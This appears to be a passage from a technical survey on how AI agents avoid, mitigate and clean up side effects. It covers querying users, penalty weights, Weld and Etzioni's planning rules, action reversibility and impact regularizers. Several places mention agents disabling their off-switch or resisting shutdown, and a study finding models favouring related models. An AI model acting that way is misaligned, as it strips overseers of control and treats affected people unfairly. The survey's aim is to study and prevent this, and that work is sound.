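All of these scores depend on guesses about other people, but an agent can sometimes ask instead of guessing. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world, such as the state of a carpet or the position of a box, into three groups. The agent knows that it may change "free" features and must not change "locked" ones. It does not know whether it may change "unknown" features, so it treats them as locked until the user tells it they are free.

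The agent then looks for the best policy that never changes a locked or unknown feature, even temporarily. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The agent maximises

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed,

subject to further equations that make x consistent with the transition probabilities.

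In their example, a robot has to switch something off in another room. It could cross a carpet or go through a door, either moving one of two boxes or taking a longer path around them. There is also a third box and another door, but no sensible route uses them, so asking about them would waste the user's time. To find the relevant features, the program first plans as if it were allowed to change every feature whose status is unknown. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. The program then plans again with the carpet off limits, and the new route shows that a box and the door are relevant too. It repeats this with different combinations of features off limits until it finds no new relevant ones.

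The user may still not want to answer a question about every relevant feature. Suppose the agent may ask once, about at most k features. For each possible question Q, it calculates the most it could regret not having asked a different one:

regret(Q) = max over π of [V(π) − V(Q, π)].

Here π is any candidate policy that changes at most k unknown features, and V(π) is its value. V(Q, π) is the value of the best safe policy the agent would have after asking Q if the features that π changes were the only free ones. The agent asks the question with the smallest regret.

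Suppose the user has already allowed the robot to open the door. The route over the carpet takes 6 steps, moving the first box takes 8, moving the second takes 9, and going around both takes 12. The robot can ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked but the first box is free. The robot then walks 12 steps when asking about the first box would have let it walk 8, a regret of 4. If it asks about either box, the worst case is that only the carpet is free, for a regret of 12 − 6 = 6. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

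This rule does not consider how likely each answer is. If users almost never let robots walk on their carpets, asking about a box would probably be more useful. It does account for how much an answer would help, which a simpler method can miss. In a version where the robot might be allowed to open a door if it closed the door afterward, a greedy method asked two questions about the door. The minimax-regret method asked one about the door and one about the carpet, because closing the door takes only one step.

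In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, the method always found a question with the smallest possible regret, and did so faster than checking every combination. Its advantage over the greedy method was largest when there were many relevant features and the robot could ask about only a few. For an agent that has no safe policy to start with, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, gives a way to ask about as few side effects as possible until the agent finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

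Asking the user seems best when the choice between very different plans depends on a few features. It works less well when the answer depends on how large the side effect is. A user may accept one footprint on the carpet but not fifty, and a yes or no can't express that.

### Setting a weight or a prohibition

The weight an agent gives to a harm determines how much of its task it will give up to prevent it. Alamdari and colleagues call this weight α₂ and describe it as a budget. In their simulated mail room, an agent that has collected a package can leave the only key in one of three places. Two of the five other agents can reach the nearest place, four can reach the second and all five can reach the farthest. The agent chose the nearest place when α₂ was 1, the second when it was 5 and the farthest when it was 25. Each of the five was equally likely to need the key, so with α₂ = 25, giving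 one more agent access was worth 25 × 1/5 = 5 steps.

Few people know in advance whether a weight of 5 or 25 is right, but judging the resulting behaviour is easier. A designer can therefore run the planner with several weights, find where the plan changes, and ask the people affected which plan they prefer. The designer can instead limit the loss to the task, as with the slack for learned penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight automatically, raising it after undesirable outcomes and lowering it after acceptable ones, until the rate of undesirable outcomes matches a chosen target.

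A high penalty weight also has a downside, which may affect someone other than the penalised agent. When Choudhury and colleagues penalised harmful favours, the agents that needed help completed fewer of their tasks, while their partners' success barely changed.

For severe and permanent harms, a fixed prohibition is usually better than a weight. Suppose losing a paper carries a penalty of 100 points and a quick command has a 1 per cent chance of losing it. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the agent will use the command whenever it saves two steps. If it does so a hundred times a day, it will lose about one paper a day. Adjusting the weight to meet a target rate of harm has the same drawback, because the weight rises only after the agent has caused some harm.

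A prohibition works only if the agent can recognise the forbidden state and has an alternative, such as asking or stopping. It also has to be narrow. If every available action has a tiny chance of losing a file, a ban on any risk would rule out all of them, and the designer would have to limit the probability of loss instead. Weights are better for common, minor harms such as delay, noise or a misplaced tool, where a ban would stop most useful work.

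### Interests that the score leaves out

A goal or welfare score protects only the people and goals that the designer included. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot trying to preserve the listed goals could disrupt its surroundings more than it otherwise would and block goals that are not on the list. The garden example of Alamdari and colleagues shows how this can happen. One agent loses 20 points whenever someone walks through its garden. If the learning agent gives that loss a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it builds a fence, losing 50 points, and a third agent then has to take the longer path too. The third agent's detour counts in the score only because the designer gave that agent a weight.

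Choosing the plan with the lowest weighted sum of losses can also put most of the burden on one person. If two people are weighted equally, a plan in which one loses 9 points and the other loses nothing has a lower total than a plan in which each loses 5. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests judging a plan by the outcome for whoever ends up worst off, giving more weight to those with lower expected rewards, or letting the members of a group vote. Each of these methods can change which plan is chosen, but none helps someone who is not on the list of people being considered.

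Agents built on language models usually have no explicit list, but they may treat some interests as more important than others. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether such agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that are not mentioned in their task. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that Claude and Gemini models showed more regard for the welfare of models from their own family than for the welfare of other models. If a lender's agent favoured related models, it could lend less to customers whose agents ran on another developer's model.

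Counting the fluents a plan changes is a poor way to choose between plans, but it is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a list of goals. A plan that blocks no listed goal but changes hundreds of fluents may harm someone the designer forgot. An agent could show such a plan to a person before carrying it out.

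## Adding steps to a plan that prevent harm or clean it up

An agent mitigates a side effect by adding steps to its existing plan. Weld and Etzioni described how a planner can find such steps by itself, given rules about what it must protect.

### Prohibitions and clean-up rules

Weld and Etzioni let users write two kinds of rule. A dont-disturb rule protects a condition throughout the plan. A restore rule requires only that the condition holds again at the end, so the agent may open a drawer as long as it closes the drawer afterward.

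Let W₀ be the starting state, Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action and Wₙ the final state. A rule's condition C can contain variables, such as f for any file, and Cθ is the same condition with particular objects in their place. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ and every step j,

if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ.

It satisfies restore(C) with respect to a goal G if, for every θ,

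if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wₙ, or G implies that Cθ is false.

Because both definitions begin with the starting state, the agent doesn't have to fix what was already wrong. Suppose a rule protects the privacy of Gore's files, but anyone can already read one of them. The agent can ignore that file but must not expose the others. For the same reason, two rules can never contradict each other. If one protects "the door is open" and another protects "the door is closed", the agent has to leave the door as it is.

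A dont-disturb rule overrides the user's order, so the agent refuses any order that would require breaking the rule. The order overrides a restore rule, so if the agent can carry out an order only by leaving one file uncompressed, it does so.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a numerical score for every state instead. They chose rules because an agent looking for the plan with the best score may have to examine every plan, while an agent with rules can stop at the first plan that satisfies them. But rules can't express trade-offs, such as accepting a little mess to save a lot of time.

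### Four responses to a threat

The planner works backwards from the goal. It picks an action that would achieve the goal, then looks for actions that would make that action's preconditions true. Before it adds any action, it compares each of the action's effects E with each dont-disturb rule. The comparison, violation(E, C), gives the circumstances in which E would break the rule. For example, if a rule protects "P or Q" and an action makes P false, the action breaks the rule only if Q is false too:

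violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q.

If the effect can never break the rule, the result is "false" and the planner adds the action. Otherwise, the planner has to respond in one of four ways.

| Response | When it is possible | What the planner does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | the effect was already true at the start | adds the action unchanged | making a file readable that anyone could already read |
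| Confront | the effect happens only under some condition | makes that condition false before the action | moving a file out of a folder before emptying the folder |
| Evade | the effect breaks the rule only in some circumstances | makes sure those circumstances do not hold after the action | archiving a file before deleting it |
| Refuse | always | drops the action and looks for another | compressing files instead of deleting one |

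The planner can confront a threat by stopping the effect from happening, or evade it by letting the effect happen in a way that no longer breaks the rule. Both are mitigation in the narrow sense, while refusing an action is avoidance if the planner finds another way to the goal. The planner turns down the user's request only if it has no alternatives left.

### Archiving before deleting

In the disk example, the rule against leaving a file without any copy is

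dont-disturb(on-disk(f) ∨ backed-up(f)).

The user wants disk use below 90 per cent, and the planner proceeds as follows:

1. It considers delete(paper), which would reduce disk use to 87 per cent.
2. It compares the action's effects with the rule. Since the action makes on-disk(paper) false, the result is ¬backed-up(paper), so deletion breaks the rule if the paper has no backup.
3. It cannot disavow the threat, because the paper is on the disk at the start. It cannot confront it either, because deletion removes the file under all conditions.
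4. It tries to evade the threat, which requires backed-up(paper) to be true after the deletion. Deleting a file doesn't affect the tape, so the paper has to be on tape beforehand. This becomes a new subgoal.
5. It finds that archive(paper) achieves the subgoal. The paper must still be on the disk for archiving to work, so archiving has to come first.
6. It checks the effects of archive(paper) against the rule, finds no threat, and returns the plan archive(paper), delete(paper).

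If the tape is full, step 5 fails and the planner will not delete the paper. Deleting the log has the same problem and would also free too little space. Compressing both files threatens nothing and reduces disk use to 89 per cent, so the planner can still do what the user asked.

Taken literally, Weld and Etzioni's wording of the test for disavowing a threat can let a planner destroy the last copy of a file. Suppose the user also wants the tape cleared for another job. After planning to archive and delete the paper, the planner considers erasing the tape, which would make backed-up(paper) false. Because backed-up(paper) was also false at the start, the planner can disavow the threat and erase the tape. Their formal definition forbids this, because the paper did have a copy at the start. The planner should therefore disavow a threat only if the whole condition, "on disk or on tape", was already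 false for that file.

### Cleaning up in a second phase

The planner handles restore rules in two phases. It first finds a plan that reaches the goal and obeys every dont-disturb rule, ignoring the restore rules. It then compares the effects of the plan's actions with the restore rules. Whenever an effect breaks a rule for an object that met the rule's condition at the start, the planner adds a clean-up goal of making the condition true again. If an action affects every object of some kind, such as all the files in a folder, the planner adds one clean-up goal for each object that met the condition at the start. It then extends the plan to achieve these goals.

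Suppose a user wants to print a compressed file, and the planner has the rule restore(compressed(f)). The first phase produces the plan "uncompress, print". In the second phase, the planner finds that uncompressing the file breaks the rule, so it adds the clean-up goal of having the file compressed again. The file must stay uncompressed until it is printed, so the planner puts the compress step last, and the final plan is "uncompress, print, compress".

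If the planner can't achieve a clean-up goal, it drops it and tries the next. In the version of the disk example with a full tape, the planner compresses both files. Suppose the user has also asked it to restore files to their uncompressed state. Uncompressing the log would bring disk use back to 91 per cent, and uncompressing the paper would bring it to 93. Either would undo the user's goal, so both files stay compressed.

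Clean-up steps can cause new harm. Weld and Etzioni's example is an agent that wipes a kitchen counter and drops crumbs on a clean floor. The planner therefore has to test every clean-up action the same way it tests the original actions. If it finds that wiping the counter would dirty the floor, it can add a step to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs as they fall.

The two-phase method can fail when the first phase chooses the wrong action. Suppose the robot that pushes a box past a vase has the rule restore(whole(vase)). The first phase ignores the rule, so it may choose the shortest route, which goes through the vase. The second phase then fails because no action can mend a broken vase, although the robot could have gone around it. The planner could return to the first phase and try other routes whenever a clean-up goal fails, but in the worst case it would search every possible way of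 reaching the goal. The later planner that made a leaking truck clean up some of its oil avoids this failure by choosing task and clean-up steps together, but it took far longer than ordinary planning.

A designer can often prevent the problem by choosing the right kind of rule. With dont-disturb(whole(vase)), the planner rejects the route through the vase in the first phase. Restore rules suit conditions the agent can easily bring back, such as a closed drawer or a compressed file.

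### How much work the rules add

Testing an action takes little time. If the action has e effects and a rule contains c basic statements, the test takes time proportional to e × c. In the disk model, deleting a file has three effects and the rule about copies contains two statements, so the planner makes at most six comparisons. The responses are also fairly quick to set up. Refusing takes a fixed amount of time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting state.

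The number of plans the planner must examine is harder to predict. Refusing an action leaves fewer plans to consider, which may speed up the search. But the remaining safe plans may be much longer, and the planner may even search forever. Confronting and evading threats add subgoals, which take time to achieve.

Weld and Etzioni were nevertheless optimistic about cleaning up, partly because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible. People have designed many of these environments to be easy to tidy, by installing dishwashers or providing undo commands. Weld and Etzioni also conjectured that an agent can usually achieve clean-up goals one at a time, in any order, without undoing earlier work. If the actions are reversible and this conjecture holds, the extra planning effort grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

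They said the failure with the wrong first action did not arise in the cases they had investigated. But these cases are weak evidence, since *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the ideas as preliminary and "as yet unimplemented". The method also assumes that the agent knows the complete starting state, every action has a predictable result, and nobody else changes anything. An agent that follows its rule can still annoy its user, for example by recompressing a file the user is still reading.

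Weld and Etzioni discuss extending the rules so that an agent also cleans up after other people, but they point out that the agent doesn't know what those people are trying to do or when they have finished. They expect users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

### When an agent can reverse an action

Planning researchers have since studied which actions are reversible. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, call an action reversible in a state s if some sequence of further actions π leads back to s:

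δ(δ(s, a), π) = s.

The sequence of steps that undoes an action may depend on the state. If one sequence works in every state where the agent can take the action, the agent can store it and use it whenever needed. Chrpa and colleagues call such an action universally uniformly reversible, and the stored sequence is its reverse plan.

In their example, a truck drives from A to B on a one-way road. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, the truck can always return by driving along them. If no route leads from B to A, the trip is irreversible. If the truck can enter only empty locations, the trip is still reversible through C when C is empty, but the same reverse plan no longer works in every state.

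Deleting a file is similar. If the agent can copy files from tape back to the disk, it can reverse a deletion only if the file is on tape. Archiving the paper before deleting it therefore makes the deletion reversible.

A reverse plan can be much longer than the action it reverses. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) describes two examples from standard planning problems. In one, an aircraft that has flown to another city has to refuel, fly back and refuel again to restore its original fuel level. In the other, an agent switches off an instrument on a satellite. Switching it on again loses its calibration, so the agent has to turn the satellite towards a calibration target to restore it. The steps needed depend on where the satellite was pointing.

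An agent often doesn't need to restore the exact earlier state. Daum and colleagues call an action rectifiable if the agent can always reach a state in which everything that was true before is true again, even if other things have also become true. For example, in one of their problems, rewinding a film is not reversible, because no action makes "the film is rewound" false. Rewinding is still rectifiable, because the only thing it makes false is that the counter is at zero, and the agent can reset the counter.

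This weaker condition ensures that goals the agent could reach before are still reachable, but someone may still have been harmed. If an action makes "there is oil on the floor" true and makes nothing false, it counts as rectifiable even if nobody cleans the floor. A designer who wants the condition to cover the oil has to describe the floor with a statement such as "the floor is clean", which the spill makes false.

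Some actions have several possible results, and the steps that reverse them may also be uncertain. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that airs a room by opening the door and the window. The window may break when the agent closes it, and no action can repair it. Airing the room is therefore only weakly reversible, meaning the agent might return to the earlier state but isn't guaranteed to.

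In a second version, the window can break only if the door is open. If the door and window were both closed at the start, the agent can close the door, trying again if it fails to shut, and then safely close the window. Airing the room is then strongly reversible, meaning the agent will eventually succeed in undoing it. This guarantee depends on the assumption that every possible result of an action has some chance of happening each time. A door that never shuts because its hinge is bent would violate this assumption.

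### How hard reversibility is to check

A designer might want a program to label every action as reversible or irreversible in advance. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2007) point out in *On Reversing Actions* that this is in one respect harder than finding a single plan, because the program generally doesn't know which state the agent will have to return to. The table gives results from *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) and *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026). An action template is a general description such as "load any package into any truck".

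| What the program has to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| An action with a predictable result is reversible in a given set of states | PSPACE-complete |
| An action with uncertain results is weakly reversible | PSPACE-complete |
| An action with uncertain results is strongly reversible | EXPTIME-complete |
| An action template is reversible for a fixed set of objects | EXPSPACE-complete |
| An action template is reversible for any number of objects, in all states that meet an arbitrary logical condition | undecidable |
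| An action template has one reverse plan that works in all states | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a plan exists in ordinary planning, and no known method solves every instance of them quickly. EXPTIME-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and any method needs exponential time or memory on some instances. For an undecidable problem, no program can give the right answer in every case.

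*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) showed that even when the length of the reverse plan is limited, checking reversibility is harder than finding a plan of similarly limited length.

These results describe the worst case, and many everyday actions are much easier to check. Chrpa and colleagues proved that if one plan reverses an action in all states, every step of that plan involves only variables in the action's precondition. For the truck, a program can therefore ignore the packages and look only at the roads. Loading a truck and moving a block also have such reverse plans. The program needs to find the reverse plan for a template such as loading only once, because the same plan works for every truck and package.

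*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) suggests checking whether actions are reversible only in states that meet the natural constraints of a task. Daum and colleagues found this useful because actions often fail the test only in impossible states, such as a robot holding a cup that is also on the table. Their own method, which treats the unknown earlier state as something the planner can look up while it plans, often worked on standard problems and in a cloud-management application, but in some domains it became too slow as the problems grew.

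An agent about to act has an easier task because it knows its current state. Before deleting a file, it can predict the result and search for a plan that leads back to the current state. If it finds such a plan, the deletion is reversible in this state, though it may not be in others. Failing to find a plan in the available time doesn't prove that the deletion is irreversible, but it is a good reason to archive the file first or ask someone. Daum and colleagues mention a stricter policy for a spacecraft controller, which could use irreversible actions only to repair failures.

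### Comparing mitigation with a detour

An available mitigating step may not be the best choice. In an invented example, an agent's quickest plan causes a harm of 10. A detour avoids the harm but costs 4 more. The agent can instead keep the quickest plan and add a mitigating step, which costs 2 and prevents or repairs the whole harm with probability p. If the step fails, the whole harm remains.

The expected cost of mitigation is 2 + 10(1 − p), so it is better than the detour when

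2 + 10(1 − p) < 4, or p > 0.8.

Mitigation is better than accepting the harm when p > 0.2, but worse than the detour when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. A two-phase planner can easily make the wrong choice in this range because it chooses the route before it considers cleaning up.

In general, if the harm is H, the detour costs D and the mitigating step costs M, mitigation is better than the detour when

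p > 1 − (D − M) / H.

The more serious the harm, the more reliable the mitigation has to be. If the harm were 100 instead of 10, p would have to exceed 0.98.

Now suppose the mitigating step has its own side effect, such as crumbs on the floor, which costs 1 whether or not the step works. The expected cost rises to 3 + 10(1 − p), so mitigation beats the detour only if p exceeds 0.9. If the side effect cost 2 or more, mitigation would not beat the detour even if it always worked.

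A fallback makes mitigation more attractive. If a clean-up step fails, a person might still be able to repair the damage at a cost of 6. If the step is preventive, the agent can check whether it worked before doing anything harmful, and take the detour if it did not. In the disk example, this means reading the copy on tape before deleting the paper.

| Plan | Expected cost | Better than the detour when | Cost if p = 0.85 |
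|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4 | – | 4.0 |
| Mitigation without side effects | 2 + 10(1 − p) | p > 0.80 | 3.5 |
| Mitigation with a side effect of 1 | 3 + 10(1 − p) | p > 0.90 | 4.5 |
| The same, with repair by a person if it fails | 3 + 6(1 − p) | p > 0.83 | 3.9 |
| The same, with a check and then the detour if it fails | 3 + 4(1 − p) | p > 0.75 | 3.6 |

The last plan has a lower expected cost than the one with repair because the agent discovers the failure while the detour is still available. This is a general advantage of preventing harm over cleaning it up. Even if the check misses one failure in ten, the expected cost is 3 + (1 − p)(0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10), and mitigation is still better than the detour when p is above about 0.78.

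The agent rarely knows p exactly. Without a fallback, overestimating p by 0.1 makes the agent underestimate the expected cost by 1, which is half the cost of the mitigating step. With a check and a detour, the underestimate is only 0.4, so a fallback is most useful when the agent has little experience with the mitigating step. If a dont-disturb rule covers the harm, the agent should not make this comparison, because the rule excludes any plan that might cause the harm.

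### Changing the environment

A person can sometimes take the mitigating step instead of the agent. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) returns to the robot that pushes a box over a rug, and adds a user who can cover the rug with a protective sheet. In Weld and Etzioni's terms, the user confronts the threat, since pushing the box dirties the rug only if the rug is uncovered. The robot's model doesn't need to include rugs. Covering the rug works even when the rug fills the whole room and the robot can't go around it.

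The robot and the user share a map of the room and take turns:

1. The robot plans its task as well as it can and shows the user some examples of what it will do.
2. The user estimates the harm. If it is within the user's tolerance, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the user picks the most useful change from a list. If no change is worth its cost, the process ends.
4. The robot makes a new plan for the changed room. If it can no longer do its task, or would lose more than a set amount of task reward, the user drops that change. Either way, they continue with the remaining changes until one is good enough or the list runs out.

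The usefulness of a change ω is

U(ω) = N(before) − N(after) − C(ω),

where N is the penalty for the harm and C is the cost of the change. Suppose the robot crosses three squares of a rug that covers nine, with a penalty of 5 for each crossing. With the costs that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein used in their simulation, covering the rug costs 0.2 per square and removing it costs 0.4. Covering it therefore scores 15 − 1.8 = 13.2 and removing it scores 15 − 3.6 = 11.4, so the user covers it.

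The user calculates these scores by assuming that the robot will keep to its present route. That assumption is safe when the user covers the rug with a sheet, because the robot's model doesn't include rugs and its plan stays the same. But if the user blocks access to the rug, the robot must take another route and may knock over a vase, so it has to make a new plan after each change. Moving the rug out of the robot's path also leaves the plan unchanged, but it protects the rug only while the robot keeps using that path, whereas a sheet protects it on any route.

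Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proved that the process never leaves the user with more harm than at the start if the user knows the robot's exact policy and tries every change on the list. The remaining harm may still be more than the user will tolerate, because the list may not include a change that is both effective and easy enough to make.

They also surveyed people about a household robot and a self-driving car, and analysed 180 responses for each. For the robot, 74.45 per cent were willing to put down a protective sheet, and 64.39 per cent of those would pay 10 dollars for it, which is about 48 per cent of all respondents. For the car, 92.5 per cent were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed, and 62.04 per cent of those would pay 50 dollars for it, or about 57 per cent of all respondents. These are only stated intentions, and the sensor changes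 the car more than its environment. Most people were also willing to tolerate the side effects. For example, 76.66 per cent would accept a robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor.

In a simulated room with 24 possible changes, the user needed to see at most five examples of the robot's behaviour to find a change that prevented the harm without affecting the robot's plan. This worked whether or not the robot could have avoided the harm by itself. The program could discard the more expensive of two changes with similar results. With only three changes left to try, it did about as well as with all 24.

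For comparison, another robot learned from a person who approved or disapproved of its actions. When it only stopped taking the disapproved actions, it did about as much harm as before, because it often replaced them with others that were just as bad. When it used the feedback to predict which other actions were harmful, it did less harm, but still more than when the room was changed instead. However, the researchers allowed the robot no loss of task reward in this test, which put feedback at a disadvantage. A robot that learns to avoid the rug usually has to take a longer route, while a robot in a room with a covered rug does not.

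Changing the environment is especially useful when many agents share it. In a second simulation, up to 300 cars drove on roads with potholes, and the authorities could lower speed limits or fill the holes. Filling a hole cost four times as much as lowering the limit there, but it helped every passing car without slowing any down. As the number of cars grew, the reduction in harm was substantial, and giving feedback to each car separately would have been impractical.

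The user in these simulations was a program that was given the penalty for every harm and a list of possible changes. A real user has to notice the dirty rug and think of the sheet. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein limit the method to harms that are not safety-critical, and recommend it for agents that repeat the same task in the same place. The sheet's cost of 1.8 is then small, because the user lays the sheet once and the robot crosses the rug every day.

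## Training a learning agent to mitigate without undoing its task

A planner can add a clean-up goal to its finished plan wherever an action breaks a rule. An agent that learns by trial and error has no explicit plan to extend, so its designer has to use rewards to encourage it to prevent and repair side effects. Designers usually do this by penalizing the agent for changing the world. But the agent can then reduce its penalty by reversing any change, including the one it was supposed to make.

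Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most impact measures:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ d(sₜ, bₜ).

Here R_spec is the reward the designer specified, bₜ is the baseline state at time t, d measures how far the actual state sₜ deviates from it, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The designer chooses the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight separately. There are three common baselines:

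- the starting state;
- the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing since the start;
- the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing in its last step only, which researchers call the stepwise baseline.

### Measuring how far the world has changed

The simplest deviation measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that a penalty based on this measure reaches its maximum after a single irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

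Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the agent might want to reach. Let R(x; y) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route from x to y and γ is a discount factor. If there is no route, R(x; y) is 0. The deviation is the average loss over all states in the set S:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state two steps away has 0.81. An action that moves the first state one step further away adds 0.09 to the sum, while an action that makes it unreachable adds 0.9.

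Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could earn on function i if it took action a in state s and then pursued i as well as it could, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

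The auxiliary functions can be random. Breaking a vase changes how well the agent can achieve every goal that involves vases, so a random set of goals will probably include some that the damage affects. In one of the paper's tests, five random functions were enough.

Unlike relative reachability, this formula counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this to penalize an agent for preventing its own shutdown. An agent that is switched off can't pursue any goal, so an agent that prevents its shutdown gains a great deal compared with doing nothing. If the formula counted only losses, the agent could disable its off-switch without penalty.

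Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a reward instead of subtracting a penalty. The agent earns extra points for remaining able to do whatever task comes next:

r_aux(s, b) = β D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s, b), where Vᵢ(s, b) is the expected value of γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b)).

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach state i, and the paper makes all states equally likely. Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from s to i. The weight β has the same role as λ, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The maximum limits the agent's credit for a future task to what it could have earned from the baseline. If the agent needs two steps to reach i and would have needed five from the baseline, it earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If i could never be reached from the baseline, it earns nothing. When actions have predictable results,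 this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### The open door

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compare baselines using the example of an agent that has to go from a house to a store. The agent must open the front door to get out, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Closing the door takes one more step.

Suppose the agent earns 10 points for reaching the store, loses 1 point per step, and loses 5 points if the vase is broken but would be whole in the baseline. For simplicity, no other change affects the score.

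If the baseline runs from the start, the agent in the baseline is still at home, with the door shut and the vase intact. An agent that leaves the door open arrives with 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 points, while closing it would give 10 − 3 = 7, so the agent closes the door.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent also has to look ahead, since the vase is still whole just after the door opens. The program runs inaction rollouts, which simulate doing nothing for a while from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compares the results. When the agent opens the door, the vase breaks in one rollout and not in the other, so the agent loses 5 points. At the next step, the baseline is to stand outside the open door, so the vase breaks in that rollout too. The agent therefore loses no more points by walking away, and it doesn't regain the 5 points by closing the door.

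| Baseline and measure | Leaves door open | Closes door |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 3 | 7 |
| Stepwise, without looking ahead | 8 | 7 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting only losses | 3 | 2 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, counting any change | 3 | −3 |

The last row follows from the choice that discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch. Closing the door saves a vase that would break if the agent did nothing. This counts as a change, so the agent loses another 5 points for preventing damage that its own earlier action would have caused.

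### The vase on the conveyor belt

The door example is a reason to use a baseline that runs from the start, but another example in the 2018 paper shows a problem with doing so. A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt.

If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so a whole vase is a deviation from the baseline. Suppose the rescue earns 10 points and the agent loses half a point for every step on which the world differs from the baseline. If it keeps the vase safe for the remaining 15 steps, it ends with 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after 4 steps, it ends with 10 − 2 = 8 points. A smaller penalty per step narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it, because the agent keeps its 10 points either way.

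This is offsetting, behaviour that counteracts the results of the agent's own earlier actions. The stepwise baseline prevents it. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent receives no further penalty for keeping it safe. With the baseline that runs from the start, whether the agent offsets depends on the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested versions with discounting, where distant states count for less, and versions without it, which depend only on whether the agent can ever reach a state.

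| Deviation measure, with a baseline from the start | Puts the vase back, with discounting | Puts the vase back, without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability of the baseline state | yes | no |
| Relative reachability, losses only | yes | no |
| Relative reachability, any change | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | some of the time | not tested |
| Attainable utility, any change | yes | not tested |

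The two versions that pass leave the agent no penalty to offset, because it could put the vase back at any time and so has lost access to no state. With discounting, the rescue puts the broken-vase states a few steps further away, which is enough to produce a small penalty. If gains in access count too, the agent is also penalized for all the whole-vase states it can now reach. The future-task reward uses discounting, and the 2020 paper acknowledges that this reward can also lead the agent to put the vase back.

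Relative reachability without discounting should therefore handle both examples correctly if it counts only losses relative to a baseline that runs from the start. It doesn't penalise the rescued vase, but it still penalises the vase broken by the wind, which no later action can restore. However, an agent trained this way has little reason to clean up. If it spills water, it could still mop the floor later, so it loses no points for the puddle and gains none by removing it.

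### Wanted and unwanted offsetting

Closing the door and putting the vase back both counteract something the agent did earlier. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans consider this offsetting desirable when it counteracts a state that was only instrumental to the task, such as the open door, but undesirable when it counteracts a consequence of completing the task, such as the vase being whole. These consequences are often the reason for the task, but designers usually reward only a sign of completion, such as the vase leaving the belt, and assign zero reward to everything else.

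The deletion test makes a similar distinction, but only for fixed plans. For learning agents, Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest keeping the baseline that runs from the start and rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step on which the vase is whole and off the belt, instead of 10 points for removing it. Keeping the vase safe for 15 steps now earns 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 points, while putting it back earns at most 4 − 2 = 2. They consider it reasonable to rely on the designer to specify such a reward, because saying what counts as a finished task is easier than listing everything the agent must not do.

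Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans raise three objections:

1. A completed state can still contain harm. If the reward for being in it is high enough to prevent offsetting, it may also be high enough for the agent to ignore side effects on the way there.
2. Many tasks have no finished state. A trading program, for example, earns its reward a little at a time.
3. An agent that goes on earning points after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off.

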